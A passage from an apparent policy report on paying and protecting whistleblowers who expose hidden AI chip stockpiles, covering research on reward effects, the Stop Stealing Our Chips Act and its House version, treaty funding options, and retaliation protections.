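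Rewards can also delay good reports. *Study says financial awards can actually discourage whistleblowers from reporting fraud* (2017), a Florida Atlantic University announcement, describes an experiment by Wainberg and colleagues. Participants were more likely to let a fraud grow before reporting it when the fraud had to reach a minimum size to earn a reward.

A chip regulator that copied the SEC's $1 million threshold would have this problem only with very small stockpiles, because about 32 H100s would reach the threshold if the fine equalled the price of the chips. But a percentage award gives informants a reason to wait even without a threshold. At a 10% share, every further 1,000 H100s would add about $3 million to the reward. The SEC's cuts for delay discourage waiting, as does the risk that a colleague will report first, though that risk would be small in a warehouse with a few loyal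 staff.

### False reports and the best size of reward

Experiments and court records cannot show how much a regulator should offer, so economists have also built models. In the model in *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (Givati 2016), informants suffer personally for speaking, and rewards may tempt people to lie. The best reward does not simply rise with the harm to informants. One explanation is that an authority must offer more as speaking becomes more dangerous, but at some point the sum needed would attract so many false claims that the authority does better to offer less and look for violations itself. The best reward also has no simple relationship to the risk of false reports. Givati finds that rewards are better than hiring more police and investigators when that risk is small.

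Hidden chips do well on this condition in one respect, because an inspector can open the warehouse and look. A court does not have to rely on the informant's word, so an innocent owner is unlikely to be fined. But the authority still has to pay for the visit, and an accusation against another state could do harm before anyone checks it.

The average quality of reports can be a misleading target, as an example with invented numbers shows. Twenty people know about a hidden warehouse, and another 100,000 in the region have heard of the reporting scheme but know nothing useful. In a given year without a reward, each insider has a 0.14% chance of reporting, and one outsider in 100,000 sends a false or mistaken report. A reward raises each insider's chance to 1% and makes outsiders ten times as likely to write in.

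| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reports expected per year | 0.028 | 0.2 |
| False or mistaken reports per year | 1 | 10 |
| Reports to check for each true one | 37 | 51 |
| Chance of a true report within five years | 13% | 63% |

With a reward, the average report is worse and the authority has about ten times as many to check, but it is nearly five times as likely to find the stockpile. Whether the reward is worthwhile depends on what each check costs and how dangerous the stockpile is. At $50,000 each, the checks would cost about $510,000 a year, while 10,000 H100s cost roughly $310 million.

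Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, included court errors and penalties for lying in their model. They found that the rewards, the penalties and the standard of proof must be set together. Where informants face severe retaliation, the authority must offer larger rewards, balanced by tougher penalties for false reports. They conclude that reward programmes cannot work where courts are inaccurate, protection is poor or the penalties for lying are mild.

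This is a problem for rewards that target a state's own stockpile. Retaliation would be most severe in that case, so the reward would have to be very large. The foreign authority that paid it might have excellent courts but no way to punish a liar who stayed in their own country. It could partly solve this by paying only after an inspection had confirmed the report, but an informant who had to flee would need some other help in the meantime.

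The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2024) summarises a study by Chao Tang and his colleagues of what a regulator can learn when nobody reports. In their model, larger rewards make silence better evidence that there is no fraud, because people who know about a fraud have a stronger reason to speak. Larger rewards do not make the informants' information more valuable.

The same reasoning applies to a verifier who starts with a 50% suspicion that a firm has a hidden warehouse with 20 insiders. With the chances in the table, five years without a report would lower the suspicion only to 47% if there is no reward, but to 27% if there is one. A reward can therefore be useful even if the authority never pays it. But the verifier has to believe that the offer would persuade insiders to report. If fear or loyalty keeps all of them quiet, a larger reward gives the verifier false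 reassurance.

### Reports to the employer

Some firms object that rewards lead employees to bypass internal channels, which denies managers the chance to correct a problem early. In Iwasaki's (2025) theoretical model, this happens only when the reward exceeds a certain level. As the outside reward grows, employees first become more likely to report internally, then less likely, until internal reporting stops. Managers may take an internal report more seriously when the employee could go to a regulator next, but a very large reward makes the regulator the obvious first choice.

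In the US data, the rewards have not reached that level. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of employees who had told their employer before suing, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points. Iwasaki's study of environmental violations similarly found no evidence of a great reduction in internal reporting by people with public-spirited motives, according to a conclusion quoted in the National Law Review. Whistleblower Network News, a site that favours rewards, reports in *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to Be Unsubstantiated* that Iwasaki set out to challenge the belief that rewards weaken companies' own controls.

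A chip regulator has less reason than the SEC to protect internal reporting. Internal reports would help if a site manager had hidden chips from head office. But if the directors had ordered the concealment, an internal report would warn them, and they could move the chips within days. In the suits that Dey and colleagues examined, employees who had first told their employer said the firm ignored the problem in 60% of cases, tried to cover it up in 10%, and opened an investigation in only 6%. These figures come from people who went on to sue, so they leave out firms that dealt with the complaint properly.

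### Whether rewards deter violations

The main effect of a reward may be to deter people from hiding anything. This is hard to measure because, as Berger and Lee explain, the SEC programme applied to all US public companies at almost the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group.

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, avoided this problem by comparing two groups of companies. Some states already paid whistleblowers who reported fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested, so those companies had faced the threat of paid informants before the SEC programme began in 2011. If rewards deter fraud, the programme should have changed the behaviour of the other companies more. Berger and Lee measured the risk of fraud with the F-score, an index of how closely a company's accounts resemble those of known manipulators.

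*Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger teaches, reports that the F-scores of newly exposed companies fell by up to 22% after the programme began. It also describes an earlier study in which Lee estimated that the state laws had reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7% and that the SEC programme had a similar effect. *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) presents similar findings by Christine Wiedman and C. Zhu, who studied accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that does not match its cash flow.

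Butler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 15% of large US public companies committed fraud between 1996 and 2004. A 7% reduction would lower that to about 14%, and a 22% reduction to just under 12%. Either would be worthwhile, but most of the fraud would remain. Managers may also have learned to make their accounts look cleaner, so the index may have fallen more than fraud did.

The largest estimate comes from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) uses several successful False Claims Act suits as case studies and compares what Medicare paid after each suit with what it would probably have paid without it. An earlier version, *Whistleblowers, The False Claims Act, and the Behavior of Healthcare Providers* (Leder-Luis, 2019), used claims from 1999 to 2016 and describes the method, known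 as a synthetic control. This method builds a comparison from other kinds of spending, weighted so that together they followed the same path as the suspect spending before the suit. Any gap between the two paths after the suit is the estimated effect.

Settlements worth $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly $19 billion, or about $10 for every dollar recovered. These figures cover only successful suits, so they do not show what an average suit achieves. Hospitals bill Medicare every day, so a settlement can show other hospitals that they should stop a particular practice, but a chip owner decides to hide a stockpile once and may already have done it by the time the first case becomes public. The government also has a record of every Medicare claim and can watch the billing fall. Nobody would have such a record of undeclared chips, so a regulator could not easily tell whether its rewards were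 deterring anyone.

Bank secrecy offers a closer parallel, because the owners of hidden accounts also rely on a few insiders to keep quiet. In *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, Johannesen and Stolper (2021) studied the effects of Heinrich Kieber's leak of customer files from LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, which became public in February 2008. German intelligence had reportedly paid him several million euros. According to a summary of their working paper, Swiss banks with links to tax evasion lost 2.2% of their market value in four days, while banks without known links lost nothing. Deposits in tax havens fell by more than 10% compared with deposits elsewhere. Later leaks had similar but smaller effects, probably because depositors already knew that an insider might expose them.

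The case shows that a foreign government can buy information from a country whose laws protect the secret, and that one leak can frighten people who had nothing to do with it. But Kieber was not answering a public offer, so the study measures the effect of a leak, not a reward. Some depositors may also have moved their money to a better hiding place instead of declaring it. Chip owners could likewise hide their chips better, by using fewer staff and telling each of them less.

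Laboratory experiments on price-fixing and bribery give a further reason for caution. Butler and colleagues review an experiment by Bigoni and others in which a reward for the first firm to report a cartel led to frequent reporting and strongly deterred cartels. In another experiment, by Abbink and Wu, firms could bribe officials, and rewards and amnesty for those who reported worked well when the two sides met once but much less well when they dealt with each other repeatedly. The staff of a stockpile would work together for years, so rewards may be less effective there.

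A firm's decision can be analyzed the same way as the informant's. Suppose the firm would be fined $310 million, the price of its 10,000 H100s, if somebody exposed its warehouse. With a 13% chance of exposure over five years, the expected fine is about $40 million. If a reward raises that chance to 63%, the expected fine rises to about $195 million, and hiding the chips is profitable only if the firm expects to gain more than that. A government pays no fine but risks the reaction of other states, so a reward would deter it only if it feared that reaction and believed that its own staff might talk.

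### Money and moral motives

Paying people for something they already think right can make them less willing to do it, an effect economists call crowding out. The payment may change how the act looks to others or to the person who does it. This matters for AI chips because Scher and colleagues rely on informants who speak out of conviction.

Butler and colleagues tested the effect in a laboratory. They divided the participants in each session into firms of three and a public of six. A manager could break the rules to benefit the firm, including its employees, at the public's expense. An employee could then report the manager, which cost the employee money and automatically penalized the manager. In some sessions, a reward more than covered the employee's cost. In some, members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face, and the researchers varied whether the public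 knew how much the manager's conduct had cost them.

Butler and colleagues found that rewards made employees significantly more likely to report, and that the money did not substantially weaken the motives that came from expecting to be judged by the public. The employees in the experiment had gained from the wrongdoing, as the well-paid staff of a hidden site would. But the punishment in the experiment was a frowning face from a stranger, which is much milder than the anger of colleagues or a charge of treason.

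Survey evidence is less favourable. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, gave a representative sample imagined cases of illegal conduct and compared the effects of rewards, penalties for silence, a legal duty to report and protection for people who report. In some cases, offering money made respondents less likely to say they would report. Like the people who answered Evan's poll in 1958, these respondents were predicting their own behaviour and had nothing at stake.

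In a field experiment for *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked staff of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report in confidence on whether their colleagues came to work. He offered some of them money for reporting an absence. Separately, he gave some of them examples of the penalties that an absent colleague might face. He found that payment could backfire. His explanation is that the staff shared the government's aim of reducing absence but disliked being paid to harm their peers.

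Of these studies, Fiorin's comes closest to a state programme, because its informants were government employees in a poor and insecure country. But they were reporting a minor offence to their own government. Someone who exposed a secret chip site to a foreign power could send colleagues to prison, so the distaste for payment might be much stronger. An authority could reduce that distaste by promising to penalise the leaders who gave the order and not the technicians, though it could hardly make that promise credible outside its own country.

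Atiq raises a different objection in the *Yale Law Journal*, arguing that even if rewards bring in more reports, it is regrettable in itself when people who once acted from fairness come to act for money. Most people would probably accept that loss to find a stockpile that could be used to train a dangerous AI system. The argument has more force against a scheme that pays ordinary citizens to watch their neighbours.

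Authorities can also offer a reward that benefits other people instead of the informant. Kelly, Lennard and Tian compared these prosocial rewards with cash in an experiment on reporting inside organisations. Prosocial rewards made people more likely to report than no reward did, and motivated them no less than cash, even though the whistleblower was financially worse off. The researchers found weak evidence that these rewards worked by making reporting seem more moral.

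If that holds outside the laboratory, an authority could let each informant either take the money or name a cause to receive it. Giving the money away would suit people who would feel like traitors if they were paid. It would also be safer for an informant who had to stay in the country, since sudden wealth is hard to explain to the security services.

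## Reward programmes for reporting AI chips

The closest thing to a reward for reporting hidden AI chips is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. The US Senate passed it in May 2026, but it had not become law by early December. It would pay people who report export-control violations involving any product that the US Bureau of Industry and Security controls, not only chips. It would not cover chips that an owner bought lawfully and left off a future register, unless Congress made the register part of export-control law.

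### What the Senate passed

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* in the US Senate in April 2025. The bill would add a section to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for BIS's export controls. The secretary of commerce, who oversees BIS, would have 120 days from the bill becoming law to open the reward programme and a secure website for reports.

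Almost anyone could apply, including people who are not US citizens. The bill excludes federal employees acting within their duties and individuals on three government blacklists: the Treasury's sanctions list, BIS's list of people barred from exporting, and the Entity List of foreign organisations and people who need a licence to receive controlled goods. Because the exclusion covers only individuals who are themselves listed, an engineer could apparently claim a reward even if her employer is on the Entity List. The bill also has no equivalent of the SEC's ban on paying foreign officials, so as written, a manager at a Chinese military institute could claim a reward for reporting its smuggled chips if he was not on any of the lists himself.

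The information must be original, on much the same terms as at the SEC. The SEC gives people who first report to another agency 120 days to send it the same information, but the Senate's bill has no such rule. If someone told the FBI about a shipment and the FBI passed it on, BIS would already have the information when the informant applied, so the informant's report might not count as original.

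Compliance officers and internal auditors face the same 120-day wait as at the SEC. They can skip it if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation, or that a report is necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". The second exception may be of little use, because smuggled chips threaten national security more than anyone's finances. The bill also denies awards for information that the informant got by breaking American federal or state criminal law, though breaking a Chinese secrecy law would not count against a claim.

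Unlike the SEC, BIS would not have to deny rewards to people convicted in the same case. A broker who helped move the chips could therefore claim one. But the bill offers him no immunity, so he might receive a reward and still be imprisoned for his part in the shipment.

BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. It would have to update the informant within 90 days and at least every 90 days after that, leaving out anything that could harm the investigation. These deadlines suit smuggling, since diverted chips stay useful for years, but they are slow for a secret training run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about 12 days.

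Informants could stay anonymous when they report, with or without a lawyer, though BIS could require a name before paying. Only information submitted under penalty of perjury can earn an award, which complicates anonymous reporting. The SEC solves this by having the informant's lawyer keep a signed copy of the form, and BIS would probably need a similar rule.

Under the bill, Commerce Department staff could not disclose information likely to reveal an informant's identity, and it would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. They could still have to disclose it to a defendant in a public case. BIS could also share it with other American agencies and foreign police, with whatever assurances of confidentiality the secretary thought appropriate. The clause allowing this may be the bill's most dangerous for informants in countries where smugglers have friends in the police.

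If the information leads to a fine of any size, the secretary "may" pay an award, which must total 10 to 30% of the part of the fine that the government collects. The secretary sets the share according to how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was, and people who report jointly split the award equally. The bill gives informants no specific right to appeal if the secretary pays nothing.

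### The fund

Under the final text of the US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), awards would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The fund would receive an amount equal to any fine the secretary collects in a case that began with, or depended on, an informant's original information. It would first pay for awards, reviewing reports, training staff and running the website. If no awards were outstanding, BIS could spend the money on other export enforcement. At the end of each year, any remaining money would go to the Treasury, except the estimated cost of future awards.

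Congress would therefore not have to provide new money, but the fund would start empty. Export cases can take years, and until the first fines arrived, BIS would have to pay for the programme from its existing budget. If BIS received a tenth as many tips as the SEC did in fiscal 2025, excluding those from the two people who sent thousands, it would have to assess about 29 a week. The bill also requires BIS to publicise the programme at its own expense. Many people who handle smuggled chips live in China or Southeast Asia, and a notice in English on an American government website would not reach most of them.

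The bill also treats confiscation inconsistently. It describes the programme as rewarding information that leads to either a fine or the forfeiture of property, but its rules on eligibility, payment and what goes into the fund mention only fines. If BIS confiscated 1,000 chips and fined nobody, the informant would apparently receive nothing.

### The House version

Representative Tom Kean introduced the US House of Representatives' companion version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, H.R. 6322, in November 2025. It has the same award range but differs in ways that matter to an informant.

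| | Senate, as passed in May 2026 | House, as introduced in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an award | The secretary may pay | The secretary must pay |
| Smallest fine that qualifies | None | More than $1 million |
| Cases brought by other US agencies | No award | The secretary may pay |
| Violations before the law took effect | Not mentioned | Covered, if the report comes afterwards |
| Information BIS already has from elsewhere | Does not count | Counts if the informant was the original source |
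| Several informants | Equal split of a joint report | The secretary decides |
| Updates to the informant | Within 90 days, then every 90 | Within 60 days, then every 180 |
| Money the fund keeps each year | Estimated cost of outstanding awards | At least $100 million, adjusted for inflation |

The House bill is probably the better offer for a serious informant. Its legal duty to pay raises the chance that a good report will lead to payment, which matters to an engineer deciding whether to risk her job. The $1 million threshold would exclude few reports of large stockpiles. The rule on older violations would clearly cover chips smuggled since the controls began in 2022. The Senate bill may cover them too, because it does not limit rewards to new violations.

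A reserve of $100 million would also make the offer more believable. At $31,000 a chip, it could cover the minimum award for about 32,000 chips even if no new fines came in. But Kean's bill would fill the reserve only from fines in cases that depended on informants, so reaching $100 million might take years.

These details may have changed, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill in April 2026. Kean's own June text, the US House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* (2026), gave BIS 180 days instead of 120 to start the programme, removed the Entity List from the exclusions, and let the secretary consider any other relevant factor when setting an award.

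### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Few members of Congress have openly opposed the bill. The House committee approved its version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's bill-tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed its version on 20 May with no recorded opposition. But the two chambers had not agreed on a text, and the bill still needed a vote of the full House and the president's signature.

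In June, Kean also tried a faster route by proposing to add the reward programme to the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so sponsors often attach other measures to it. The committee that decides which amendments reach the floor allowed more than 300 and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. It is unclear whether the committee allowed Kean's.

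In FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), 22 policy specialists who wanted tighter chip controls asked congressional leaders to put five measures in the defence bill. The reward programme was not among them. The letter came four weeks after the Senate vote, so the signatories may have thought the reward bill could pass on its own.

By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) listed three chip bills in the Senate's version: the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling; the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports; and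 the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the bills needed approved all three for the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act was not among the three, so it probably missed the defence bill. If the House does not pass the act before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and the Senate will have to vote on it again.

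The Chip Security Act would still affect informants. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Commerce Department would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, and that chip manufacturers would have to report credible information about diversion. A location check cannot reach a chip that is boxed and switched off, so such chips would still have to be found through people or paperwork.

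The duty on manufacturers could help or hurt a paid informant. If Nvidia told BIS about a suspicious customer, an employee who reported the same customer a week later would not have original information. If Nvidia withheld the warning, the employee could report Nvidia itself. Provided the courts treated the silence as an export-control violation, the award would be much larger than one from a fine on an obscure dealer, because Nvidia could pay a larger fine.

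### Arguments for the bill

A diverted shipment starts as a lawful sale, so its paperwork often looks correct, and BIS has to learn of the violation from a visit or a witness. BIS's enforcement budget, which CNAS calculated is small compared with smugglers' profits, limits how many visits it can make.

Senator Mark Warner's office, in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that have each handled more than $100 million in transactions. If BIS collected a fine equal to one $100 million deal, the whistleblower's award would be $10 million to $30 million, which might tempt even an employee who shared in the profits.

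Another reason given in the House bill is that rewards may push firms to improve their own checks. A distributor who thinks any sales clerk might report a dubious order has more reason to refuse it. Research on corporate fraud gives this claim some support.

The bill is likely to work best against companies with assets that the United States can reach, such as server makers, distributors and cloud providers. Their staff see orders that make no commercial sense, and the companies can pay large fines. The bill is much weaker against small resellers abroad, because BIS may be unable to make them pay and some would close and reopen under another name. Smugglers often use shell companies, so even if an informant accurately describes a whole deal, the only firm BIS can fine may have no money.

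### Other American schemes

Some people who know about smuggled chips can already seek a reward through other programmes. The National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, an article from a law firm, describes two. The False Claims Act might apply if a smuggler also committed customs fraud, or if a server company lied about its chips to win a federal contract. The Justice Department's Criminal Division also runs a pilot programme that, according to the article, accepts reports of import and export violations from people in the private sector. When the department launched the pilot in 2024, it offered a share of forfeited property in cases above $1 million and kept full discretion over payment.

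The US Treasury can pay informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in larger cases of money laundering or sanctions violations. A chip smuggler who moves money through a chain of shell companies may commit both offences. An employee of a company listed on an American stock exchange could also report to the SEC if the company had misled investors about smuggling. Both programmes pay informants only if the authorities collect money from the case.

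The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme offers fixed sums, often up to $10 million, for information about terrorism, state-backed hacking and some other threats. The department pays from its own budget, whether or not it collects a fine. Chip smuggling to China does not appear to be one of the programme's general subjects, but Congress could add it. A fixed sum would at least give an insider in a foreign state programme a reason to come forward.

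There is little evidence yet on how much insiders contribute to chip cases. The Justice Department charged three people in November 2025 with smuggling chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and three more in the Supermicro case in March 2026. It is unclear whether an insider prompted either investigation. The cases also cannot show what a BIS reward would add, because BIS offered none at the time.

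### When nobody pays the fine

An informant promised a share of a fine gets nothing if the authority cannot collect it. Suppose an informant reveals 1,000 undeclared H100s, bought for about $31,000 each, or $31 million in total. The table compares a share of the fine with a share of the chips' value, using the same 10 to 30% range and assuming that the authority sets the fine equal to the price of the chips.

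| Who holds the chips | Amount collected | Award from the fine | Award from the chips' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large firm that can pay | $31 million | $3.1–9.3 million | $3.1–9.3 million |
| A shell company with $500,000 | $500,000 | $50,000–150,000 | $3.1–9.3 million |
| A foreign dealer with no assets in reach | Nothing | Nothing | $3.1–9.3 million |
| A government | Nothing | Nothing | $3.1–9.3 million |

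The informants take similar risks in the first three cases and far greater ones in the fourth. Yet the informant who exposes a government earns the least when the award comes from the fine. US law lets BIS fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, so the award in the first row could reach $18.6 million, but this does not help informants in the last two rows.

An award based on chip value could also tempt smugglers to inform. At the lower grey-market price, one and a half times the manufacturer's, a gang selling 1,000 chips would make $15.5 million before costs. Five equal partners would each get $3.1 million, the same as the smallest award. A partner who trusted the authority to pay him and not prosecute him could earn as much by informing as by selling. A driver or warehouse worker on ordinary wages would gain far more by informing.

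The authority could also pay sooner, without waiting for a court to settle the fine, because it would only need to find and count the chips. Faster payment would make the same award worth more to the informant.

A reward set at a fixed percentage of the chips' price should have a floor and a cap. For 16 H100s, the limit in the MIRI draft, the reward would be $50,000 to $150,000, which may be too little for someone who has to leave the country. For 100,000 H100s, it would be $310 million to $930 million, far more than anyone would need to be persuaded to report them. The reward could also be set per H100-equivalent instead of by price, since the danger depends on computing capacity and market prices fall as newer chips appear.

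Fraud is a more serious problem. If the authority confiscates the chips it finds, nobody can profit by planting their own, because they would lose $31 million of hardware to earn at most $9.3 million. But a treaty might let the owner keep the chips after registering them. The owner could then hide some chips, have a friend report them and share the award. To prevent this, the authority would have to confiscate the chips or impose a penalty larger than the award, which would be difficult if the owner were a government.

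### Who could pay instead

The simplest way to pay for the rewards is a fund that all treaty members contribute to. The contributions would be small compared with the value of the chips. If members declared ten million H100-equivalents and paid $3.10 a year for each, the fund would receive $31 million annually, enough to cover the minimum award for 10,000 hidden chips. It would spend little in years when nobody found any, so it could build up a reserve. Deciding on payment would be awkward because the accused state would also be a member, and it might call the informant a liar, refuse its next contribution or try to delay the vote. The rules would need to leave the decision to the inspectors once they had counted the chips.

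Szilard wanted the accused state to pay the reward. To make refusal harder, each state could deposit, say, $100 million in a neutral bank when the treaty took effect, and the verifier could draw on the deposit after confirming a report. A state could still withdraw from the treaty and demand its money back, but other states would notice, and the demand would look suspicious if it came just after an accusation.

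Selling the seized chips would work within one country. The authority could sell them to a registered owner and pay the informant from the proceeds, even if the reseller were bankrupt. The award would shrink as the chips lost value. If the case took several years and the 1,000 chips sold for half their original price, the award would fall to between $1.55 million and $4.65 million. If a treaty required inspectors to destroy illegal chips, there would be nothing to sell. Between states, inspectors would first have to get the chips out of the country, and a government that had hidden them would be unlikely to cooperate.

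The Senate's bill could use this method with a small change. It already lists forfeiture as grounds for a reward, so Congress would only need to count the proceeds of confiscated goods towards the award and the fund. That would help informants who expose shell companies holding valuable inventory, but not those who report chips already inside China, where BIS cannot seize them.

A rival state could also pay whistleblowers from its own budget. This needs no treaty and can happen quickly, as when German intelligence reportedly bought Heinrich Kieber's bank files. But this option looks most like espionage, and the paying state might keep the information secret instead of passing it to inspectors.

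### Whether to pay informants at all

Proposals for AI treaties differ on whether to reward whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues left rewards out of the MIRI draft because they may look like paying citizens to betray their country. Baker and colleagues, writing more generally about how to verify agreements, list rewards as an option.

Rewards that look like payment for betrayal could make it harder to get a treaty signed. A government might accept protection for whistleblowers as a matter of conscience and still refuse a clause that offers its officials millions of dollars from abroad. An informant who becomes rich is also easy to portray as a traitor. That would weaken the appeal to duty that Scher and colleagues rely on, and could put off others who would have spoken for free. The field experiment with Afghan education staff, which found that payment could backfire, suggests that this is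 a real danger.

However, an appeal to conscience works only on people who think the stockpile is wrong, and a government can keep such people away from it. Money may persuade others, such as a technician who does not care about the treaty but is in debt, or an official who has fallen out with his superiors. Rewards could also make the people in charge trust their staff less, so that they use fewer people or give up the plan. Without rewards, these effects would be lost in the cases where inspectors have the fewest other sources.

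If every member state agrees in advance to the same reward and its own citizens can claim it, paying an informant is part of the agreement, unlike a bribe from a foreign spy. Clark and Sohn took this approach when they asked the UN General Assembly to make rules on rewards. The difference might not matter to a security service that arrests an informant, but it would matter to other governments deciding whether the arrest broke the treaty.

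Even if a treaty offered no rewards, any member could still pay informants through its intelligence service, and the others could not easily find out. Open rules for rewards might reduce these secret payments, especially if informants could claim from the common fund only by giving their information to the inspectors.

The accused government would probably say that a paid witness had invented the story. An inspection could settle the matter, but if the government refused one, other states would have to judge the claim without seeing the chips.

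Rotblat disliked rewards but accepted that informants should recover their expenses. A treaty could define these generously to include lost salary, the family's move and a pension. For an engineer who earned $150,000 a year and could never go home, twenty years of lost salary would be $3 million, almost the same as the smallest award for 1,000 chips. A government might more readily sign a promise of compensation than a promise of a reward, even if the cost were similar. Compensation also depends on the informant's losses rather than the size of the stockpile, so nobody would gain by waiting for more chips to arrive before reporting.

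## Legal protection for people who report

Legal protection complements rewards by reducing what an informant can lose. It may deter an employer from retaliating, replace lost pay or remove the threat of prosecution. Courts can provide much of this protection to employees of a private firm, but far less to an official who exposes a government's own stockpile.

### What an employee can lose

Whistleblowers are most likely to lose their jobs. An employer can also take away their duties, refuse them a reference or warn other firms about them, which matters in an industry as small as AI chip supply. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which gives them another way to put pressure on employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares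 in 2024 because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

An employer can also sue a whistleblower for disclosing trade secrets. The proof of a hidden stockpile is likely to be invoices, serial numbers or site plans, which a company can claim are trade secrets. Since 2016, US law has protected people who give a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protection does not cover disclosures to foreign governments or international inspectors, so an engineer who sent a chip inventory straight to a treaty verifier would lack this defence unless Congress widened it.

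### How often employers retaliate

In the corporate fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% of the employee whistleblowers named in the press said that their employer had fired them, pushed them to resign or greatly changed their duties. These whistleblowers were few, and all had exposed frauds large enough to make the news, so people who reported smaller matters may have fared better.

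Survey estimates of retaliation against ordinary workers are less stable. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, asks people who reported misconduct at work whether they faced retaliation. In the United States, 21% said yes in 2013, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. The actual rate is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in seven years, so the differences probably depend on how the survey worded the question and whom it reached.

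It is harder to establish whether fear of retaliation keeps people silent. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, who also worked on the large study of False Claims Act suits, tested this in 2021 using complaints about workplace safety. American states pay different unemployment benefits and raise them at different times. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly but do not make workplaces more dangerous. After benefits rose, employees filed more complaints with the federal safety regulator.

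This is good evidence that people weigh the cost of dismissal before they report, although an unsafe machine is easier to recognise than an undeclared warehouse. The finding probably applies best to low-paid workers. California has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week, which replaces about half the pay of a warehouse worker on $45,000 a year but only 16% of the pay of an engineer on $150,000. A modest guaranteed income after dismissal might therefore be enough to get drivers and warehouse staff to report, while engineers would need something closer to their salary.

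### Whom the laws cover

The table compares the main American and European protections as they stood in late 2026. The third column assumes that a chip register exists and someone has left chips off it.

| Law | Status | Would a report of undeclared chips count? | Independent contractor | Warehouse employee | Worker abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate only | Only if the chips also broke export controls | Probably not covered | Covered | Doubtful |
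| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Probably for a running cluster, less clearly for boxed chips | Covered | Covered | Doubtful |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Rarely | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's general labour law | In force | Yes, if state or federal law required the declaration | Usually not covered | Covered | Doubtful |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | In force | Only if the chips were part of a breach of the AI Act | Covered | Covered | Unclear outside the EU |

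### The two American bills

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward reports of export violations and forbid employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass a whistleblower. Under the text that the US Senate passed in May 2026, an employee could sue in federal court and, if successful, would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. Anyone who knowingly gave false information would lose the protection.

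The bill might not protect people who speak to their manager first. It defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the secretary of commerce, yet it lists reports to an employer among the acts it protects. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled on a similar mismatch in the law covering SEC whistleblowers. It held that the law's ban on retaliation did not protect Paul Somers, a dismissed executive who had reported suspected violations to his superiors but not to the SEC. A sales clerk who questioned a suspicious order and lost her job before writing to BIS might also have no claim.

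The bill also has no provision for contractors. Its remedies suit employees, so a self-employed cooling technician who lost a maintenance contract probably could not sue. A warehouse worker employed by a logistics firm could sue, because the ban applies to all employers, not only chip companies.

People who are not US citizens could claim the bill's rewards, but those who work abroad might have no protection from retaliation. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer for Siemens in China, who lost his job after raising suspicions of corrupt sales there and in North Korea. The court held that the SEC law's ban on retaliation did not apply to events abroad. The chip bill has no clause extending its own ban overseas, and its subpoenas would apply only to witnesses inside the United States. Malaysia's 2010 whistleblower law protects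 people who report to Malaysian agencies, so neither country's law would probably protect a technician there who wrote directly to BIS.

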